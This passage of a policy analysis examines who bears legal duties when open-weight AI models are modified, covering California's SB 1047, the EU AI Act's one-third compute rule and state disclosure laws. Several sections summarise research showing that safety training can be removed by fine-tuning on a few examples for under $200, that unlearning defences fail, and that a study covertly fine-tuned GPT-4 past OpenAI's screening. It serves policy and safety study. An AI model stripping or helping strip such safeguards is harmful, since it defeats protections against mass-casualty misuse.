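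The main objection is that the original developer is then responsible for other people's choices, which it cannot prevent. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Timothy B. Lee noted that Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with bomb-making but probably could not stop people from fine-tuning the refusals away. He concluded that the only way to comply might be not to publish the models. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm".

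Mowshowitz answers that if any change ended the original developer's responsibility, developers of open-weight models would never be responsible for anything. This is convincing, since it would be strange for $600 of someone else's fine-tuning to release the developer of a $120 million model from its duties. But it does not follow that the modifier should have none. Both can have duties, and each is better placed for different ones. The original developer can test the model before release, while the modifier knows what it changed and where it is running the result.

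Williams and colleagues suggest lighter duties for a limited group of modifiers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities or reporting incidents. They also warn that a compute threshold is a poor way to choose the group, because modifiers can game it and it misses small fine-tunes that remove safeguards. SB 1047 could instead have based a duty on conduct, for example by requiring anyone who knowingly publishes a covered model without its safeguards to report serious incidents they learn of. Criminals would have ignored this duty too, but it would have applied to the companies and hobbyists who publish these versions openly, however little they spent on computing.

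## Whether the final SB 1047 would have banned open-weight release

SB 1047's control test kept its shutdown clause from effectively banning open-weight release. But the duties that determined whether a developer could release a model applied even to models outside the developer's control, and they covered copies that other people might modify. Critics argued that no powerful open-weight model could ever meet those duties. Senator Wiener called this false. The final text mostly supports him, though it would probably have stopped developers from publishing the weights of some models that they could legally have hosted.

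### Duties that covered other people's copies

The California Legislature's final text required a developer to write a safety protocol before it started training a model. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, the bill's term for certain kinds of disaster. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning, giving the model new tools and removing its safeguards. Testing only the version the developer meant to release was therefore not enough.

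Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so. The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives to those models.

The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had strengthened this clause in June because it worried that the earlier text, which told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, might only require them to try not to. The committee's version said "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". This made the test depend on how likely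 a disaster was, which helped developers because almost any powerful tool can contribute to a disaster in some circumstances.

A few lesser duties also applied whether or not the developer controlled the model. The developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and keep its test records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, an open-weight developer might have had to keep its records forever. This would have been a nuisance, but any company that could afford to train a covered model could have done it.

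### What counted as a critical harm

The bill's definition of critical harm covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that led to mass casualties. It also covered one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition also included other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

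Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that this list was too broad. He objected that it covered "incremental and cumulative harms", and that criminals can use nearly any digital technology to cause losses on this scale, as they use messaging apps for fraud. He was right that damage from a series of cyberattacks could add up to $500 million. But ordinary fraud by human criminals would not have counted, however large the total, unless a court stretched the catch-all to include it.

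The bill did not define "materially enabled". The June text had only "caused or enabled", so the word "materially" presumably excluded trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's emails. If an attacker combined the model with other software, the harm counted only if the model had contributed materially to what that software could do.

The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. If a poisoner had used a model that only repeated a textbook's description of a toxin, the result would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill. It might have counted if the model had helped the poisoner work out why a particular batch had failed, because a textbook would not explain that.

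This exclusion covered information but not actions, which mattered for open-weight developers. It did not apply if a model carried out a cyberattack by itself, even if a skilled hacker could have done the same. Before 20 June the exclusion was broader, because the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The committee narrowed it because the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, on the grounds that its maker could have stabbed them without it.

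The alternative source also could not be another covered model or a derivative of one. A developer therefore could not use the exclusion to defend a release by showing that a rival's covered model already gave the same help. The developer could have pointed instead to a model below the bill's thresholds.

### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

Until August, the safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the bill, this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in a letter to Wiener that the bill gave no other guidance. The August amendments changed the standard to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm.

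Under the earlier standard of reasonable assurance, the developer had to have good grounds for believing that the model was safe. The final bill's standard of reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer that tests thoroughly but misses something may still have met it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill, concludes that the change probably made the safety standard less rigorous but the law more predictable, because courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care.

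Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, wanted the protocol to carry more weight. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that he feared the result would be close to strict liability (liability without fault), especially for open-weight developers.

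That exaggerates the duties of care, since a developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. But the ban on releasing dangerous models did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it applied whenever an unreasonable risk existed, however carefully the developer had looked for one. A court would probably have considered only risks that the developer knew about or should have discovered, as courts generally do in negligence cases. The drafters could have removed the doubt by stating that limit in the ban.

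### The effective-ban argument

Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI gave the clearest version of the argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024). He argued that the bill would prevent developers from publishing any covered model. It required them to show that a model was safe before releasing it, which they could not do if anyone could cheaply retrain the model for any purpose. In his view, companies that hosted their models would be unaffected, because they could build safeguards into the surrounding system and keep control of them.

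Howard was right that modifiers can remove safeguards, as later experiments confirmed. His example was Dolphin, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 that someone had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2's output called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, while Dolphin's described the camps in detail. The bill allowed for this by listing the removal of safeguards among the modifications that a developer had to test for.

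It is also largely true that the original developer had to answer for modified copies, at least on the reading the bill's sponsors intended. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this her first objection in an opinion article for Fortune (2024). She argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models and would "pull back and act defensively". In an August 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener that developers would naturally respond by no longer releasing open-source models (Lofgren 2024).

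Li overstated the liability, because a developer was liable for misuse only if it had broken a duty, for example by testing carelessly or by publishing despite an unreasonable risk. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Regulating the Future* (2024), describes the duty of care as covering "foreseeable" misuse, far less than every possible use. Li also worried about "budding coders", who would have been covered only if they spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered one. Her concern for universities is more serious, because although they rarely train models of that size, they study the ones that large companies publish and would have fewer to study if those companies stopped.

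Brooks had a better version of this objection. He wrote that the bill required a developer to guarantee that nobody could misuse its model for a catastrophe "even with ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors". "Guarantee" was wrong, because by then the bill required only reasonable care. But the $10 million figure was fair, because the sponsors intended the original developer to remain responsible for fine-tunes below that cost. An attacker with that much computing power could remove safeguards and might also teach the model something new. The final text did not specify how well-funded an attacker the developer had to plan for.

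### Where the argument fails

An open-weight model would not necessarily fail, even if modifiers can remove any safeguard and the developer must answer for the result. Removing a model's refusals exposes dangerous knowledge only if the model has some. In Howard's example, Qwen 2 had presumably already learned about the camps in its original training, so Dolphin's makers only had to stop it from denying that the camps existed.

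A developer can therefore tamper with its own model before release and test the result, as OpenAI later did with its gpt-oss models. If the tampered version is no more useful for causing harm than a library, and an attacker with a realistic budget could not make it more useful, the model poses no unreasonable risk under the bill, and the developer could publish it without safeguards that survive tampering.

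Models differ greatly in how much they know and can do, which weakens the reply Howard would make, that models are like pen and paper, neither safe nor unsafe in themselves. Pen and paper give every would-be bomb-maker the same small amount of help. The bill also covered a short list of catastrophes, which a developer can test for much more easily than harm in general.

Suppose three developers each train a covered model that refuses dangerous requests. Each then removes the refusals from a test copy to see what the model can do.

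| What the tampered copy offers | Publishing the weights | Hosting the model |
|---|---|---|
| No more than public sources | Allowed | Allowed |
| Some extra help, hard to measure | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| Substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon | Probably prohibited | Allowed if the safeguards are good enough |

The bill would have treated the third model differently depending on how its developer released it. A developer that hosts the model can monitor users and repair safeguards, so the risk might be reasonable, whereas publishing it would give everyone a copy they could tamper with. Brookings concedes that a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous abilities, given how cheaply people can remove safeguards. Wiener (2024) therefore went too far when he assured Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, in a July letter, that the bill "does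 nothing to stifle" open-source development.

The bill's defenders could reasonably answer that its purpose was to stop such releases. The committee said the prohibition applied "only in extreme cases" and called it the minimum that Californians should expect. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported the bill partly because the harm from an open-weight release can be irreversible.

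### Models at the frontier

Ball objected mainly to the bill's future effects. He believed that it would make open-weight models "challenging, if not impossible" at the frontier, and he made clear that he did not mean the frontier of 2024. If all leading models eventually have dangerous abilities once somebody removes their safeguards, the prohibition would in effect ban open-weight release of every one of them, though developers could still publish weaker models.

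This is a sound reading of the text. But Ball conceded that if models became that dangerous and companies published them anyway, something like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" to reduce the harm. He opposed the bill because he saw no good evidence that this was happening yet. His disagreement with Wiener was therefore largely about how soon models would become dangerous and whether lawmakers should act before they did.

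The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, went further in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It noted that no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations, and argued that the bill seemed designed to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The $100 million cost threshold would have prevented a complete freeze. At $6 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 1.7×10^26 operations. If computing prices fell by 80%, it would buy about 8.3×10^26, and a developer could train and publish a model of that size without coming under the bill.

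### Uncertain cases

The bill's vagueness would have mattered most for models like the second one in the table. Ball pointed out that, depending on how a court defined "precise instructions," people could already trick nearly all models into giving them for a cyberattack. A critical harm also required mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so the instructions alone would not have qualified. But a developer would have had to estimate the risk of such an attack in advance, and a jury would have assessed that estimate after the attack.

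The comparison with similar developers could also have counted against open-weight release. If most developers of comparably powerful models hosted them and monitored their users, an open-weight developer's precautions would have looked weak beside theirs. Ball also pointed out that the bill did not specify how much performance a developer had to give up to make its model harder to misuse.

The duty to make a model's actions traceable required tracing an action to a model, not to the person using it, and only "to the extent reasonably possible". Brooks read the duty more broadly and thought it would require surveillance incompatible with open release, as if a paper company had to monitor what its customers write. A developer might have met the duty by building a hidden statistical pattern into the model's output, even though a determined person could modify the model to remove it. A court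 could in theory have held that publishing a model was careless because hosted models are easier to trace, but that would have been a surprising result for a bill that reserved a seat on its oversight board for the open-source community.

Brooks's leading example, his objection to the duty to protect a model against misuse and unsafe modification, was even weaker. That duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not extend to downloaded copies.

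The defenders disagreed about when the state could act. According to Brookings, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The Future of Life Institute believed that a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before then. The bill's text supports the institute's reading, because it required harm or an imminent threat for the main civil penalties but not for a court order. An early order would have been especially valuable for open-weight models, since copies cannot be recalled after the weights are published. But the bill gave developers up to 30 days after a model's first release to send the state their risk assessment. Unless a whistleblower came forward or the published protocol gave cause for concern, the attorney general might have learned of the danger too late.

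### Whether existing law already did the same

Wiener and Brookings argued that the bill changed less than its critics claimed, because developers already had a duty of reasonable care under tort law. In his July letter, Wiener noted that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. A developer that was careless in publishing a dangerous model therefore risked liability with or without the bill.

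Andreessen Horowitz replied that tort liability for software is limited in practice. Most software comes with a contract, and California courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic losses when a contract governs the relationship. This argument is weak for the disasters the bill addressed, because victims of a biological attack would suffer physical injury and have no contract with the developer.

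The firm was right, though, that the bill went beyond tort law. It added testing and audits, penalties based on the cost of training, and a prohibition that applied before anyone had suffered harm. It also left existing liability in place, so developers would not have faced less liability overall, even though the new liability was, as Wiener pointed out, narrower than the old. Tort law already gave developers good reason to hesitate before publishing a model with clearly dangerous abilities. The bill would have made more difference to a developer that was unsure about its model, because the developer would have had to run the tests and record the results.

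### The veto

At a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom worried that the bill could have a "chilling effect", "particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. He also wanted to protect California's lead in AI, saying "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024).

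Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open-source or open-weight models. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence.

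Newsom had therefore expressed concern about open weights in public, but he did not give it as a reason for the veto. It may still have influenced him. In his veto message he warned against curtailing innovation, which could include open-source development, and Fortune (2024) reported that he chose Li to lead a group of researchers who would propose new safeguards. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

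If lawmakers had rewritten the bill to address Newsom's two main criticisms, the changes would have had opposite effects on open-weight developers. Rules for small but dangerous models would have covered developers that SB 1047 did not cover. Rules for high-risk uses would have applied mostly to the people who deploy a model, much as Howard had proposed in urging lawmakers to regulate the deployment of AI systems and not the release of models.

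## The EU's one-third rule of 2025 and the experiments on cheap modification

SB 1047 would have made modifiers responsible for a new model once their fine-tuning passed a fixed amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but doesn't specify when it does. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, supplied a test under which modifiers take on a developer's duties once they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Experiments show that people can make a model much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of that amount.

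### A third of the original training compute

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider is usually the developer. If a company uploads its weights to a download site, the provider is the company, not the site.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

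Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so to reach the one-third threshold, a modifier would have to train on about a third as much data as the original developer did.

Some developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its own thresholds. That threshold is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission also uses 10^23 as a rough test of whether a model that generates language counts as general-purpose.

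| Original model | Training compute, as far as the modifier knows | Compute the modification must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 2×10^26 operations | 6.7×10^25 |
| Systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3×10^24 |
| No systemic risk | 3×10^24 operations | 10^24 |
| No systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3×10^22 |

The first row uses the model from the SB 1047 examples, with computing priced at $6 million per 10^25 operations. A modifier would have to spend about $40 million on computing to become a provider. The $24 million fine-tune, which would have created a new covered model in California, used 4×10^25 operations, a fifth of the original training compute, so its maker would have no provider's duties in the EU. If the developer had kept its compute figure secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the threshold would drop to about $2 million of computing, and the same fine-tune would cost twelve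 times that much.

A modifier can therefore become a provider because the developer did not disclose the computing resources it used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these among the information that providers must prepare for the authorities, but not among the information they must give to companies that build on their models. People who modify open-weight models can count the parameters themselves, so to estimate the compute they only need to find out how much data the developer used.

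The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would cover people who make modest changes to large models but not people who make thorough changes to small ones. The drawback is that the allowance grows with the original model, as it did under California's short-lived 25% threshold. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the allowance is 33 times the amount at which the EU presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk.

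The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Their wording leaves some room to pursue a modifier who uses very little compute to strip the safeguards from a leading model, since that arguably changes the model's systemic risk. But the Commission assures modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. A reader of both documents could reasonably conclude that small fine-tunes carry no provider's duties, whatever their purpose.

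A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. A developer could publish weights under a licence that rules out use in the EU, and any European company that used the model anyway would take on the provider's duties.

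The Commission mentions control of the weights only in a footnote. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's own service, it can be unclear who has modified the model, and the Commission suggests that an important factor may be who controls the weights. In that case the developer does, so the modification might count as the developer's own. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model controls the weights of that copy, so the same fine-tune could be the developer's responsibility if the model is hosted and the user's if it is open-weight. The Commission's AI Office published a further FAQ in 2026, under which duties may depend partly on "operational control over the resulting system", according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

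### What the modifier and the original provider owe

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document its changes (but not the original model), have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the new training data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines limit the documentation duties to the modification itself, but do not limit these heavier duties in the same way.

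The Commission makes the modifier responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies, though the Commission never says so, that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them. Those would include the cheap removal of safeguards, which is about as foreseeable as any modification.

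The original provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's "lifecycle", which starts with the main training run and continues while people use the model. The guidelines contain no control test that would limit this duty to copies on the provider's own servers. But the provider's measures only have to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and the guidelines do not require it to be able to shut down other people's copies. An open-weight provider could probably comply by following reports of misuse, testing popular modified versions and applying the lessons to its next release. It is much less clear what the provider would have to do if it discovered a grave danger after publishing the weights and no longer had an effective way to reduce the risk.

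The rules therefore do not amount to a ban on open-weight models with systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may still argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission will consider evidence that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but not an argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

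### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of its duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider does not have to publish the training data or code, so an open-weight model under the Apache licence can qualify even though it isn't fully open source.

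Kimi K3 probably does not qualify for the exemption, because larger companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes separate commercial licences for particular uses and restrictions that depend on the number of users. The exemption gives providers little room to protect their revenue, but it allows some precautions against misuse. A licence can prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A provider can also check the identity of people who download the model.

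The exemption exists partly because a published model is already fairly transparent. Researchers can examine the weights and architecture directly, which makes some documentation less necessary. They can learn little from the weights about what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those subjects still apply.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights can make up for missing documents, but it can't replace testing a model for dangerous abilities, and it makes any danger harder to contain. This reasoning is weaker for the documentation duties, which also apply in full to these models, because the weights of a large model are just as public as those of a small one. Those duties may be justified because the authorities need to know how the developer trained and tested the most powerful models, which the weights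 do not show. Many leading open-weight models lose the exemption. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took nearly four times the 10^25 operations at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce these duties, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the EU adopted that summer, did not delay it. The postponements that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. (The firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. This is probably a slip, though it could refer to a revised version.)

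On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on other people's models to report problems. The CADE Project reports that the office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

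Modifiers are unlikely to be a priority. The Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third mark at first, and described the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

### How little training removes safeguards

A compute threshold for modifications is poorly suited to safeguards, because a small amount of training can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of the much larger Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, and another that needed about 100 examples.

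These models are several years old, but greater size and better training do not seem to have solved the problem. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more when the model is larger.

To become GPT-4's provider under the EU's one-third rule, a modifier would need roughly 20 million times as much data as the California committee thought was enough to start changing the model's behaviour.

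GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model, so this kind of tampering is possible even when a model's weights are not published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting the release of weights would leave the more fundamental weakness in place. This understates what a host can do, because it can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning and cut off anyone it catches submitting harmful data. Screening can fail. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. But OpenAI could at least withdraw that version after discovering the problem.

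People also damage safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions might therefore remove some of the model's safeguards without knowing it.

Cheap modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues summarise research by Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from various ways of improving a finished model. Most of the methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These gains apply to the tasks that the researchers measured and may not extend to others, but an attacker who wants help with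 one dangerous task doesn't need the model to improve at the rest.

### Whether tamper resistance holds

If developers could build safeguards that took a lot of compute to remove, a compute threshold would be a better guide to danger. Much of the research has focused on "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. The people who invent these defences often report that they survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, the best have lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. (Each step adjusts the weights once, usually based on a small batch of examples.) Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

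Tse and colleagues explain that some unlearning hides dangerous knowledge instead of erasing it. In one set of experiments, researchers recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to it.

Filtering works better because it prevents the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, whose survey O'Brien co-wrote, report that the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of this fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues find that studies of this type show no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

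*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so an attacker might not need to restore the missing knowledge. It is unclear how much help such a model would be in practice. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

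Filtering was less successful for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective, and suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer carries it out. Developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Filtering also seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and worse for narrow topics or general tendencies such as producing offensive text. Cybersecurity is particularly hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

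Even a successful defence may cost little to overcome. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker who wants to teach a filtered model something dangerous must also find suitable training data. This could be a bigger obstacle than the computing, though nobody has established how big. Filtering can therefore slow tampering and increase the expertise it requires, but the compute needed remains far below a threshold based on a third of the original compute.

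### Worst-case tests before release

Because safeguards are so fragile, an open-weight developer learns more by testing what its model can do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the fine-tuned versions with other open-weight and hosted models. They concluded that even these versions stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability.

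This is better evidence than a test of the model's refusals, and OpenAI's staff were probably more skilled than almost anyone who would attack the model later. But the company was testing its own product against its own thresholds, and its conclusion depends on how good its fine-tuning was. If researchers later find better training methods or connect the model to better tools, the published weights could become more dangerous than the test suggested.

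When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. Most other models' technical reports did not mention tampering. There is also no standard procedure for these tests. Fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model, and a safeguard that withstands one attack may fail against another. Results can also vary with small choices in how the testers set up the training.

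Tse and colleagues propose that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. An open-weight developer has to consider every group that might obtain the weights, including well-funded organisations with their own data. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the modified model, people with no technical skill can download it.

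Under their framework, a developer publishes the weights freely only if the risk remains broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line", such as those for biological threats, the developer suspends the release. The developer should also repeat its tests after any significant change to the training, the model's tools or the planned release method.

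### What compute measures and what it misses

Compute measures how much someone has invested in a modification, which has advantages for a regulator. Modifiers can usually calculate the compute before they start, and anyone who can afford a third of a leading model's training can also afford to document and test the result. The original developer is also least able to predict the effects of very large modifications.

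But compute is an almost useless indicator of danger. A company that spends $40 million teaching a model European law might become its provider, while someone who spends $200 removing its safeguards would not. SB 1047's thresholds had the same weakness. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because one low enough to catch a fine-tune on 100 harmful examples would also catch nearly every harmless fine-tune, including most of the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Harmful and harmless fine-tunes differ mainly in the content of their training data, which compute does not measure.

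### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Williams and colleagues propose duties for modifiers, but only when the original model is already subject to regulation. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to think the result could be unacceptably dangerous, such as an explicit warning from the original developer or heavy use of compute. It would have to register with the authorities, explain its changes and plans, and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective precautions, such as confining the model to a restricted environment.

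This duty would cover the $200 fine-tune without burdening a company that weakened the safeguards by accident. Criminals would not register, but the duty could still reach many modified models, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Download sites, which now struggle to identify models that break their rules, could remove such a model simply because it was unregistered.

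Williams and colleagues would not impose these duties yet. They recommend that regulators start with voluntary guidance and watch for harm, because verified cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce". That position is reasonable for language models, but the record for image generators is worse. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Waiting for evidence is also riskier when the possible harm is a biological attack.

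The main alternative is to require the original developer to anticipate modifications. Williams and colleagues favour this, but concede that many of the usual measures are impractical for open models. That leaves testing tampered versions before release and deciding whether to publish. This approach fits the experiments well, because the cheapest modifications are the easiest to foresee and only the original developer can act on them before copies spread. However, as with SB 1047, a strict duty of this kind could effectively ban open-weight frontier models.

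If only the original developer had a duty, regulators would also be unable to act directly against anyone else who modifies the model. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by setting up a separate company to do fine-tuning the developer was not allowed to do.

Lawmakers could instead rely on general liability. Tort law already requires modifiers to take reasonable care, and it can cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. It suits commercial modifiers who specialise in one field, since they can often foresee what might go wrong. But victims would have to prove what a modifier did to the model and that this caused their injury, which is difficult without the modifier's records. Williams and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could ease this burden with a presumption of responsibility. Liability would still do little if the modifier were anonymous, or if a disaster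 caused far more damage than the modifier could pay for.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes moving the controls into the chips that train and run models, for example by having the chips keep verifiable records of training runs. This could help detect large modifications. But removing safeguards takes so little computing that the system would have to examine a huge number of small jobs, many of them on older chips without the necessary features. It would also have to tell harmful training data from harmless data.

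The strongest proposal for dealing with cheap tampering would require the original developer to test for it and place a light duty on anyone who knowingly removes a powerful model's safeguards and publishes the result. The one-third rule could still apply to very large modifications. EU law already imposes much of the testing duty on providers of models with systemic risk, provided the Commission interprets their responsibilities to include foreseeable fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not clearly impose the second duty on anyone.

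## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 and 2026

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, three states passed frontier-model laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or bans publishing the weights of a dangerous one. New York's legislature passed such a ban in June 2025 but dropped it in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul.

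### California's SB 53

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, who published their final report in June 2025. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to carry out their recommendations, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

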